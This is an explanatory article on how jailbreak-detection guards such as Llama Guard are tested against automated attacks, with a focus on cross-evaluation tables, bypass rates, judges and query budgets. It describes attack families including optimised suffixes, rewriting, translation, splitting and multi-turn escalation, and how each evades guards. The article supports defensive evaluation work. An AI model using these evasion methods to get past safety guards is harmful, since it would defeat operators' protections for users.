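# Testing jailbreak detectors against automated attacks: how guard-versus-attack tables are built, read and used

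## Guard models, jailbreak attacks and the table that crosses them

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels text going into or out of a chat model as safe or unsafe. Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but this training fails on some inputs. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation built to make it fail. Companies use guards to catch what the chat model fails to refuse. People wrote early jailbreaks by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also built attack generators, programs that automatically turn a list of harmful requests into jailbreaks.

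Attack generators work in very different ways, and a guard that blocks nearly all the prompts from one may pass most of the prompts from another. Researchers therefore test every guard against every attack under matched conditions and report the results in a cross-evaluation matrix, a table with one row per guard and one column per attack. Each cell usually holds a bypass rate, the share of the attack's prompts that the guard labels safe, so lower is better for the defender.

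### Where a guard sits and what it returns

The target model is the chat model or agent that a guard protects. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort guards by whether they act before the prompt reaches the target model, while the target model is computing, or after it has written a reply. In all three cases, the guard returns either allow or block, and if it returns block, the system replaces the reply with a stock refusal.

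Write P for the prompt, R for the target model's reply and G for the harmful goal. With a guard on the input, a jailbreak succeeds only when

Assess(P) = allow and JUDGE(R, G) = True,

where Assess is the guard's verdict and JUDGE is the person or model that decides whether the reply serves the goal. With a guard on the output, Assess takes R instead of P, and a guard in the middle takes features from inside the target model. Both conditions have to hold. A prompt can slip past the guard and then meet a refusal from the target model, in which case the guard has failed and the attacker still has nothing.

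According to the model card for Meta's 2025 guard *Llama Guard 4 12B*, an input guard can stop a request before the target model begins to respond, while an output guard gives the model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely and blocks only bad replies. In some internal tests, Meta found that input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but led to more refusals overall. Output guards also catch harmful replies to requests that look harmless. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis produced with NVIDIA (itself a publisher of guards), gives the example of a media agent that receives a benign prompt and makes an inappropriate image. The drawback of output guards is delay, because the system may have to hold back a reply until the guard has processed it. Some products use both positions,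 and a single guard can often score the prompt and reply in one call.

### Llama Guard 3 as an example

Llama Guard 3 8B dates from July 2024 and still appears as a row in tables from 2026. Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, describes it as a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for content safety classification. It classifies by generating text. Its input is a template that lists hazard categories, followed by the conversation. Its output is either "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates.

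The fourteen categories are violent crimes (S1), non-violent crimes (S2), sex-related crimes (S3), child sexual exploitation (S4), defamation (S5), specialized advice (S6), privacy (S7), intellectual property (S8), indiscriminate weapons (S9), hate (S10), suicide and self-harm (S11), sexual content (S12), elections (S13) and code interpreter abuse (S14). The first thirteen follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added the last for models that run code.

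Nearly all of these categories are kinds of harmful content. Llama Guard 3 has no "jailbreak" label for prompts written to trick a model, so its categories help against a disguised request only to the extent that the harmful subject is still recognizable. Meta warns in the model card that the guard, being a language model, may be open to adversarial attacks.

The written verdict is binary, but there is a finer score behind it. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and in Llama Guard 3 the first output token carries the verdict. So one can skip the text and take

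s = probability that the first output token is "unsafe".

The operator picks a threshold t and flags the input when s is at least t. A jailbreak with a score of 0.3 gets through at a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged at 0.2. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, on both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. "Llama Guard 3" is therefore a range of classifiers, one for each threshold, and a row in a table shows only one of them.

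Meta built this guard's training set from the English data behind the first Llama Guard, which consist of Llama 2 and Llama 3 replies to prompts from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm. It then added human and synthetic data for seven more languages and for tool use. It also added harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse, to lower the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that the guard flags). Meta lists no prompts from attack generators apart from synthetic attacks on code interpreters, so the guard was probably not trained on most of the attacks in a jailbreak table's columns.

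The name "Llama Guard 3" commonly causes two confusions. First, a row labelled only "Llama Guard 3" could refer to the 8B model or to a smaller guard, *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, which is listed in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue. Meta built the smaller guard on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and it has thirteen categories. Second, the 8B model is also used as a judge. QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, uses it to grade chat models' replies in a safety test, which measures the chat models rather than the guard.

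### What has succeeded it

Meta released Llama Guard 4 on April 29, 2025 (Hugging Face, 2025). It has 12 billion parameters, handles images as well as text, and keeps the same fourteen categories. Meta pruned Llama 4 Scout, a larger model with many specialised sub-networks, down to the one sub-network that all inputs share, then trained what remained on safety data. Its gains over its predecessor on text are modest. On Meta's own test of output filtering, F1 (a score that combines precision with recall, the share of harmful inputs that a guard flags) rose 8 points in English but did not rise across seven other languages.

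*TRACE* (2026), which tabulates guards by base model and year, lists no Meta guard later than Llama Guard 4. Newer guards from other developers include Qwen3Guard, YuFeng-XGuard and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in three sizes in 2025 after training on 1.19 million examples, while YuFeng-XGuard, from 2026, was trained on 2.8 million. Papers still include Llama Guard 3 in their tables. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tests versions 3 and 4 alongside all of these newer guards, and *UniGuard* (2026) includes the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 among its baselines as a widely used guard. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists the same model as Meta's latest release, although that had been out of date for more than a year.

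### Encoders, reasoners and probes

A guard model doesn't have to generate text. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released on the same day as Llama Guard 4, is an encoder that comes in sizes of 22 million and 86 million parameters. It turns the whole input into a numerical representation, which a final layer converts into label probabilities. Meta recommends it for detecting prompt attacks, whatever the topic of the request. Llama Guard is the model for detecting harmful questions that are asked plainly, without such an attack.

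Small encoders are attractive because they are fast. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current generative guards at 1 to 9 billion parameters. At that size, a verdict takes on the order of seconds on an ordinary processor. The larger Prompt Guard is roughly a ninetieth the size of Llama Guard 3.

Other designers do the opposite and have the guard write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written safety policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text violates it. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 also accepts criteria from the user and has an optional thinking mode. An operator can therefore change the rules by editing text, whereas a guard with fixed labels might need retraining. However, the guard has to generate its reasoning before each verdict. Wang and colleagues warn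 that more interpretable guards may also introduce reasoning errors or give attackers something new to target.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the target model's activations as input. These are the long lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next while the model processes a prompt. A probe adds little computation because the target model produces the activations anyway. But it requires access to the target model's internals, so a company that uses a closed model through an API cannot install one. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* studies how signs of adversarial intent develop from layer to layer, and compares its approach with four guards that take only the raw text as input, including Llama Guard 3.

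All of these can appear as rows in the same table, along with ordinary chat models prompted to act as guards. *BELLS-O* (2026) lists both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 alongside Llama Guard 4, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models differ in size by several orders of magnitude, and some were originally built for other tasks.

### The attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that alter a request in the same general way. Families also differ in the access they need to the target model. White-box attacks need the model's weights, while black-box attacks need only a way to send prompts and read replies. Some attacks need an intermediate level of access, to the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens.

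Human-written templates wrap the request in fixed text, so the same template can be used for any request. The attacker needs only black-box access. Popular templates circulate in public, so developers can train against them.

An optimised-suffix attack appends a string found by a search algorithm to an otherwise unchanged request. The standard example, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), computes gradients through the target model's weights and typically produces unreadable strings. Random-search versions need only the model's output probabilities. Suffix search can require many queries. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) recorded about 256,000 per request for GCG on Vicuna, an open chat model.

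In rewriting attacks, a second language model rewords the request, receives the target model's reply and tries again. PAIR, the best-known example, has only black-box access and produces prompts in readable prose. It averaged 34 queries on the same model.

Splitting attacks break a request into parts that each look harmless, while disguising attacks substitute words or encode the text. Most of these attacks are black-box. An attack that hides the request from the guard still fails if the target model can't recover the meaning.

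A translation attack puts the request into another language, usually one in which the target model has had little safety training. The example in the literature is Zulu. This attack also needs black-box access.

Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over several messages, starting with something benign. Crescendo steers the conversation gradually toward the harmful topic, while X-Teaming uses several cooperating language models to plan and revise the conversation. These attacks require an ongoing chat with the target model. A guard that checks each message separately does not evaluate the conversation as a whole.

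The boundaries between these types of attack are loose. AutoDAN runs a genetic algorithm, which puts it with the optimised attacks in Wang and colleagues' scheme, yet its output is readable text like that of a rewriting attack. A column headed "GCG" or "PAIR" is therefore more informative than one headed "optimisation". Access here means access to the target model. The attacks in a column of a guard table may have been generated without any feedback from the guard, and an attack that does adapt to the guard is a harder test.

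### Why one score per guard is not enough

Papers that introduce guards tend to lead with an average. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 92.1 over seven prompt benchmarks for HaloGuard's 4B input model, compared with 86.2 for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's average includes a 100.0 on prompts from HarmBench and a 68.9 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. The columns here are datasets. When the columns are attacks, an average can mislead in a more damaging way, because attackers choose which attack to use.

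Take two guards and two attacks, with invented bypass rates:

| | Optimised suffixes | Many-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 5% | 60% |
| Guard B | 45% | 10% |

Guard A is much better against suffixes and guard B much better against conversations. A plain average treats the two attacks as equally common, and on that basis B is slightly better, letting through 27.5% of attacks to A's 32.5%. If suffixes make up a share w of all attacks, A lets through 60 − 55w percent and B lets through 10 + 35w percent. These rates are equal at w = 5/9, so A is the better guard when suffixes are more than about 56% of attacks, and B is better below that. At three quarters suffixes, A lets through about 19% and B about 36%.

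An operator may not face a mixture of attacks. Someone who runs a service that accepts one prompt and no follow-up can ignore the right-hand column and should choose A. Someone who expects attackers to find the weakest point should compare the worst cells, 60% for A and 45% for B, and choose B, though B also does poorly. Each of these operators needs the four cells, which can't be recovered from the two averages.

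### From HarmBench to PandaGuard

The practice of testing many attacks against many systems developed in 2024. Earlier papers on attacks calculated success rates and costs in different ways, so their results could not be compared. *HarmBench* (2024) ran 18 automated attack methods against 33 language models, and its stated aims were breadth, comparability and robust metrics. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) credits it with a clear threat model, a fixed taxonomy of harmful behaviours and a reproducible scoring method, where many earlier datasets had relied on ad hoc metrics. HarmBench's large comparison tested the attacks against chat models, not yet against guard models.

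JailbreakBench, from the same year, added defences to the table. Chao and colleagues collected 100 harmful behaviours and a harmless counterpart for each, then ran four attacks against four chat models to test several defences. On Vicuna, the results for two of the defences match the invented pattern above almost exactly. One is a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. The other, Erase-and-Check, deletes parts of a prompt and uses the original Llama Guard to check what is left. The numbers are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded.

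| | GCG suffixes | A public human-written template |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 90% |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 90% |
| Erase-and-Check | 17% | 1% |

The perplexity filter is the better defence against GCG, but it had no effect on the template, which is ordinary English, or on PAIR, whose success rate stayed at 69%. These results somewhat overstate how well the defences work, because Chao and colleagues reused jailbreaks found on the undefended model, so the attacks could not adapt to the filter. They note that such a replay gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

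Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) then scaled up the design with PandaGuard, a framework that implements 19 attacks and 12 defences and covers 49 target models. By their count, AISafetyLab, a comparable toolkit, had 16 defences but only one target model, and HarmBench had 33 models and no defences. PandaGuard treats attacker, defence, target model and judge as interchangeable parts, so a researcher can hold three fixed and vary the fourth. It uses Llama 3.1 8B for every attack that needs a language model to generate text, so that an attack's column doesn't look strong merely because a better model generated its text.

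The accompanying benchmark, PandaBench, runs 9 of the 12 defences. Crossing those 9 with all 19 attacks and all 49 models would make 8,379 cells. The benchmark used about 3 billion tokens. Shen and colleagues concluded that no single defence was best on every dimension they measured.

PandaGuard includes many defences that are not strictly guards, such as those that reword the user's prompt or add reminders to it, and one that adjusts the target model's internal states. Wang and colleagues, also in 2025, compared only guardrails. They reported the share of jailbreaks that pass the guard separately from the share that go on to draw a harmful reply from the target model, and also measured false positives and added delay.

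## What one cell of the table measures

Papers fill a cell with either the bypass rate, which is the percentage of attack prompts that pass the guard, or the attack success rate (ASR) of the whole system, which counts only the prompts that pass the guard and also get harmful help from the target model. A bypass rate describes the guard, whereas a system ASR also depends on the target model and the judge that grades its replies.

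### Bypass rate and attack success rate

Suppose an attack generator produces n prompts, P₁ to Pₙ, for harmful goals G₁ to Gₙ, and the target model would answer them with replies R₁ to Rₙ. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, where Assess is the guard's verdict and JUDGE the judge's, the two rates for an input guard are

bypass rate = (number of prompts with Assess(Pᵢ) = allow) ÷ n

system ASR = (number of prompts with Assess(Pᵢ) = allow and JUDGE(Rᵢ, Gᵢ) = True) ÷ n.

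Wang and colleagues call the bypass rate the "pass guardrail rate". Any prompt that counts towards the system ASR also counts towards the bypass rate, so the ASR can't exceed the bypass rate on the same prompts. The difference between them is the share of prompts that pass the guard but which the target model refuses or fails to answer usefully.

Suppose a guard lets through 30 of 100 prompts. If the target model refuses 25 of those 30, the ASR is 5%. If it refuses only 5, the ASR is 25%, although the guard's bypass rate is 30% in both cases. A cautious target model can therefore make weak guards look strong, and it shrinks the differences between the table's rows. The bypass rate is better for comparing guards because it doesn't depend on the target model, and measuring it doesn't require running that model. But someone who wants to know how often harmful help will reach users needs the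 ASR, measured with the model they plan to deploy.

The bypass rate is harder to compute for output guards, because an output guard is right to label a reply safe when the target model refuses. Wang and colleagues therefore count a miss only when the guard fails to detect harmful content in a reply, so someone has to judge the replies before computing the rate. If a study counted all "safe" labels as misses, an output guard checking the replies of a model that refuses everything could have a bypass rate of 100% without making a mistake.

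### Why multiplying two averages can mislead

Some studies estimate the system ASR from two separate measurements. One example is Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, who built a detector that tracks how the target model's internal representation of a prompt changes from layer to layer. They report an "evasion attack success rate" (eASR), which they define as the probability that an attack both jailbreaks the model and escapes detection. They compute it as

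eASR = ASR × (1 − recall),

where ASR is the success rate against the target model itself and 1 − recall is the detector's bypass rate.

The definition and the formula are not equivalent. By the rules of probability,

P(jailbreaks and escapes) = P(jailbreaks) × P(escapes, given that it jailbreaks).

The formula replaces the last term with the escape rate over all attacks, including those that would have failed anyway. This is correct only if successful attacks are as likely to escape detection as unsuccessful ones.

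Suppose 40 of 100 attacks would succeed against the unguarded model. If the guard catches 80 of the 100 but only 24 of those 40, its catch rate is 80% overall but 60% on the attacks that matter.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard flags | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Guard passes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The formula gives 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%, but the true figure is 16%. The formula uses the guard's recall over all attacks, which is 80%, when it should use its recall over the dangerous ones, which is 60%.

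The error can also go the other way. An ASR of 40% and a bypass rate of 20% only show that the joint rate is between 0% and 20%. In general, for an ASR of a and a bypass rate of b, the joint rate is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. A prompt that hides its purpose well may get past both the guard and the target model's refusal training, and the formula gives too low a number if many attacks do this. It gives too high a number if many attacks hide their purpose so thoroughly that the target model can't work out what to do.

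The shortcut causes little error when the guard catches almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect, an existing detector that works from the target model's internal activations, against an attack tuned to evade it. On the chat model Llama 2, the ASR was 0.81 and the eASR 0.78, which implies a recall of about 4%. Given those figures, the joint rate must be between about 0.77 and 0.81, whatever the dependence between the two events. The product could be far off for guards that catch a good share of attacks and miss a good share. A study can avoid the problem by recording both verdicts for every prompt and counting the prompts that get past the guard and also draw a harmful reply.

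### How many tries each request gets

The query budget is the number of tries that an attack may make on one harmful request. The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it is usually a share of goals: a request counts as a success if any of the tries works. If every try has the same independent chance p of succeeding, then the chance of at least one success in K tries is

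1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try of an attack has probability p = 2% of getting past a guard, the chance that at least one of 60 independent tries gets past the same guard is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%. A reader therefore can't tell which of two guards is better by comparing a single-try cell of 2% with a best-of-60 cell of 70%.

Some published comparisons report attack success rates (ASRs) side by side even though the attacks had different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper that reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method, which varies the target model's text-generation settings, and 0.31 for the suffix attack GCG. The new method sampled 392 replies per request and passed the best one to the judge, while GCG was judged on a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

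They then sampled 50 replies to each harmful request without any attack, using a high randomness setting, and measured an ASR of 0.83 on the smallest Llama 2 chat model. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods that used the same requests and about 50 tries, the best method scored 0.88 on that model. The judges were not identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent strength could have come from the number of tries.

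Changing the attacks' budgets can also reverse their ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna. A fictional-scenario attack with one reply per request scored 32%, and a rewriting attack with up to 25 replies scored 64%. When both had at most five replies, the fictional-scenario attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The revised set-up also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

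The formula above predicts the result for a whole column poorly, because requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests have a 4% chance of success per try and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but the success rate after 60 tries is about 46%, not 70%, because more tries never help with the impossible half. An attack that learns from its failures also violates the formula's assumption that tries are independent.

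Most guards give the same score every time they get the same text, so resending a prompt that an input guard has blocked achieves nothing. If an input guard flags a plain harmful request, it will flag it all 50 times, and resampling would no longer reach 0.83. Extra tries help against an input guard only if the attack generator changes the prompt between them, so the useful number for a column in a guard table is how many distinct prompts each request got. Resampling can still work against an output guard, because the reply is different each time.

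Varying an attack's settings also gives it extra tries, though less visibly. A researcher who runs ten versions of an attack and reports the best has in effect taken a best of ten over the whole test. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two measures that would reveal this. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the best version's ASR minus the average over all versions. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded. It matters more than any single version's ASR to a defender who expects attackers to try several versions.

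### Checking that a disguised prompt still asks for harm

A high bypass rate is evidence of a weak guard only if the prompts are still harmful after the attack has changed them. Attack generators that reword, split, translate or encode a request sometimes destroy its meaning, and a guard that labels the result safe is then correct. A table of bypass rates would still count that label as a failure, so an attack that replaced every request with a question about gardening would have a bypass rate near 100%.

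In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 11 jailbreak methods on 12 target models with a stricter judge. Some methods, typically those that restate, decompose or repeatedly optimise the request, scored far lower than in their original papers. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to semantic drift, in which the prompt moves away from the original question, the target model answers the new one, and a lenient judge records a success. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem with translation into rarely used languages. Vicuna's final replies to 31 of 50 translated requests merely translated the request back into English.

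To avoid this, a study can have a separate judge, either a person or a model, compare each disguised prompt with the original request and decide whether it still asks for the same thing. This is easier than the guard's job, because the guard never gets the original. The study then drops the prompts that fail the check before computing the bypass rate. Suppose a guard passes 30 of 100 prompts, and the judge finds that 12 of the 100 have lost their harmful meaning, including 10 of the 30 that passed. The guard has then passed 20 of 88 valid attacks, so its bypass rate is 23% instead of 30%. The number of dropped prompts is also worth reporting, because an attack that ruins half its prompts is weaker than the bypass rate for the remaining prompts suggests.

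The same check can be built into the attack generator's training. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers and guards against each other, mainly for code security but also for jailbreaks. Its jailbreak attacker is rewarded only if its prompt stays on the original topic and the target model's reply is harmful. Without the topic condition, the attacker could be rewarded for prompts that had drifted to a different request.

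The original requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large published comparison and found some that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The comparison had reported an ASR of over 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A guard that correctly allowed harmless prompts like these would get a worse score for doing so.

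### How far the judges can be trusted

A system ASR also depends on how a judge grades the replies. Researchers can't grade thousands of them by hand, so they use automatic judges, which range from lists of refusal phrases to large language models with detailed scoring instructions.

The choice of judge can move an attack from first to last in a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open chat models with 50 requests each and applied three judges. Translation into rarely used languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when success meant that the reply contained no listed refusal phrase, the highest rate of the eight attacks. The rate was 62.7% under a classifier trained on human preferences. It was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight, under a language model following the written criteria of StrongREJECT, which cover whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The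 StrongREJECT criteria were not stricter for every attack, since they gave the fictional-scenario attack a success rate of 37.3%, while the classifier found no successes for it.

Such disagreements don't show which judge is right. That takes human labels, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges against two human-labelled datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 request-and-reply pairs, each labelled by three people. JailMeter-Eva, which Huang and colleagues built, has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini with explicit refusals removed, and 73 are successful jailbreaks. Five of the six judges need a general-purpose language model to run, and Mu used the same one for all five.

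The best judge on both sets was JADES, which divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. HarmBench's classifier was third, with 88.3% on JailbreakQR. JailbreakBench's judge, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, did worse. It agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time on JailMeter-Eva, but only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successes were successes according to those labels.

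JailMeter is itself one of the six judges. It extracts the parts of a reply that bear on the original request, discards the rest, and then decides whether what remains is a complete answer. In their own tests on the 330 replies, Huang and colleagues report 97.27% accuracy for it. They also give precision and recall for its rivals, from which one can work back to the ASR that each judge would have reported on exactly the same replies:

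| Judge | Replies counted as successes, of 330 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | 22% |
| JailMeter | 74 | 22% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 116 | 35% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 305 | 92% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 0 | 0% |

JailbreakRadar's judge found 72 of the 73 real successes but also labeled 233 failures as successes. The Llama Guard-based judge labeled every reply a failure, so it found none of the 73. Its accuracy was still 77.88%, because 257 of the 330 replies were failures. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose a judge.

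The two evaluations disagree about some judges. JailMeter didn't make Mu's top three on its own dataset. StrongREJECT had an accuracy of 80.89% and a recall of 25.71% in Huang and colleagues' tests, far below its result in Mu's comparison on the same 330 replies. The most likely reason for the gap is that Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o mini, while Mu ran it on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with its refusals removed. So a paper should name both the judge and the model it runs on. Both sets of results also call for caution because each dataset comes from a team that built one of the judges. JADES's result on JailMeter-Eva is more persuasive than its result on JailbreakQR, because JADES's own developers made JailbreakQR.

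Judge errors distort ASRs in a predictable way. If the true success rate is α, then on average

measured ASR = (judge's recall) × α + (judge's false positive rate) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues show how two equally safe systems can have different measured attack success rates (ASRs). Both systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first, the judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%. On the second, its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%. The judge's errors could also differ between the rows of a guard table, since different guards let different replies through.

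When a system is safe, most of the successes the judge records are false positives. If 1% of attacks truly succeed against an unguarded model and the judge wrongly accepts 5.8% of failures, the measured ASR will be above 5%, mostly because of judge error. A guard reduces this problem somewhat, because a blocked prompt produces no reply for the judge to misclassify. A large query budget makes it worse, so a judge that is good enough for single replies might be useless for a best-of-50 cell. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate, given 50 independent chances per request, would record a success on about 39.5% of requests even if no attack ever worked.

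### When a guard is also the judge

Using a guard as the judge, as QCRI does with Llama Guard 3, is a problem when the table also has a row for that guard.

The clearest case is an output guard that also judges which attacks succeeded. If Llama Guard 3 did both jobs with the same settings, an attack would count as a success only if the model labeled the same reply safe as guard and unsafe as judge. That is impossible, so its ASR would be 0% against every attack, however many harmful replies got through.

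The bias is subtler with an input guard, because the guard labels the prompt and the judge labels the reply. But a model that fails to recognise some kind of harm in a prompt may well fail to recognise it in the reply. Attacks that got past the guard this way would then count as failures, so the guard's row would look better than it should, while the particular weaknesses of other guards would not be hidden in this way.

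A second judge can help detect this. Pahwa and colleagues include WildGuard, an open guard with 7 billion parameters, both as a row in their table and as a judge. They repeat the measurement with Llama Guard 3 as judge.

| Guard in front of the target model | ASR, judged by WildGuard | ASR, judged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| WildGuard | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| Pahwa and colleagues' guard | 4.6% | 5.3% |

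When Llama Guard 3 replaces WildGuard as judge, WildGuard's row gets worse by 0.7 points, the same as the row below it, so this comparison shows no sign that WildGuard's judgements are biased in its own favour. However, two judges can make the same errors, and the Llama Guard-based judge had zero recall on JailMeter-Eva, so agreement between them should not be treated as proof.

Training can introduce a similar circularity. A guard that learns from a classifier's verdicts will probably learn some of its mistakes, and a test that uses the same classifier can't reveal them. Pahwa and colleagues therefore trained their guard with one HarmBench classifier and used other models to judge the final results. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend using different judges to guide an attack and to grade it. They acknowledge that their own study didn't fully separate these roles, since one Qwen model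 wrote or steered the prompts for two of their attacks and was also one of the final judges.

### Comparing cells from different papers

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of ASRs. The ASRs must measure the same kind of quantity, which rules out comparing a single-try rate with a best-of-60 rate. Each must also be a valid measurement of its quantity, which is doubtful if the judge is unreliable or the requests aren't harmful. Comparisons within a good table can meet both conditions because one team runs every cell in the same way, but comparisons between papers rarely do.

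Pahwa and colleagues' guard cut ASR from 36.0% to 4.6% in the table above. Suppose a second paper reports a cut from 36% to 2%. The two papers could differ in the denominator, the judge and how they deployed the defence, so the matching starting points don't establish that the second defence lets through less than half as many attacks.

Any one of these could account for a gap of that size. Pahwa and colleagues use as their denominator all 1,725 items of WildGuardTest, a labelled test set that mixes harmful and harmless prompts. If half of a test set is harmless, an ASR of 5% over all items is the same result as 10% over the harmful ones. In Huang and colleagues' data, the same 330 replies gave ASRs from 0% to 92% depending on the judge. Deployment matters because an ASR can describe either a separate guard in front of an unmodified chat model or a chat model retrained to refuse, and the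 second involves no guard verdict.

Even within *Peer Pressure*, the same method produces different numbers on a different test. On 320 held-out HarmBench requests, scored by HarmBench's own judges, the ASR fell from 41.5% to 7.2%. The relative reduction is more stable, at 87% on WildGuardTest and 83% on HarmBench. One reason to expect this is that harmless items in the denominator shrink the ASR by the same factor with and without the guard, so the factor cancels when one ASR is divided by the other. A paper that reports both ASRs therefore lets readers calculate a ratio that is easier to compare across tests than either ASR alone. The ratio still depends on the target model, the judge and the query budget.

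## Building the table: attacks, thresholds and harmless queries

The cells of a cross-evaluation matrix are comparable only if they come from matched conditions, so the researcher has to make most of the decisions before the first attack runs. In order, the steps are:

1. Fix the list of harmful requests.
2. Choose the guards and the attacks, and add a row with no guard.
3. For each attack, decide whether to make the prompts once and replay them to every guard, or to run the attack afresh against each guard.
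4. Give each attack the same query budget in every cell of its column.
5. Set each guard's threshold on harmless prompts.
6. Run a separate set of harmless prompts through every guard.
7. Judge the disguised prompts, and also the replies if the cells hold attack success rates.
8. Report an uncertainty interval for every cell.

### Choosing the harmful requests

The requests should be distinct, clearly harmful and possible to fulfil in text. Chao and colleagues found that many older datasets contain duplicates or requests that no model could fulfil. They wrote 55 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests and took the rest from existing sets. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, an older list of 520, after earlier researchers had removed the near-duplicates.

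Duplicates matter because a guard that recognises the subject of a request may well flag every disguised version of it. Ten prompts built on one request therefore carry less information than ten prompts built on ten requests. If n prompts come from requests that each supply m of them, a standard approximation from survey statistics is

effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the guard's verdicts on two prompts from the same request. With 100 requests, ten prompts each and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 182 independent ones. With ρ = 1 they are worth 100.

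*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on the twelve attack families released with MTK, Zhang and colleagues' detector based on how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer. One family, SAA, puts a request into a template and adds an optimised suffix. The released SAA prompts were an extreme case because they all shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix. A column of 500 such prompts tests a detector against many suffixes but gives almost no information about how it performs on other requests.

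Tehabsim and colleagues built a replacement, SAA-850, from 850 different requests, 520 from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI, another list of harmful instructions. They combined each request with the SAA template and one of the released suffixes. The table gives MTK's results on both sets. Recall is measured at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts from real users. AUROC is the probability that a random attack prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

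| Target model | Recall, one request | Recall, 850 requests | AUROC, one request | AUROC, 850 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.918 | 0.851 |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.850 | 0.745 |

Recall barely changed, so MTK's failure against SAA on three of the four models did not depend on the single request used in the original 500 prompts. But AUROC fell on Llama 3 and Vicuna, where using only that request had made the detector's ranking look better than it was.

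As a control, Tehabsim and colleagues removed the suffix from the same 850 prompts. Recall rose to 93.5% on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3, so the suffix causes most of the misses there. On Vicuna recall rose only to 6.7%, so most misses there have another cause. Because the team did not optimise the suffixes again for the new requests, SAA-850 may understate what a fresh run of the attack could do.

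### Choosing guards and attacks

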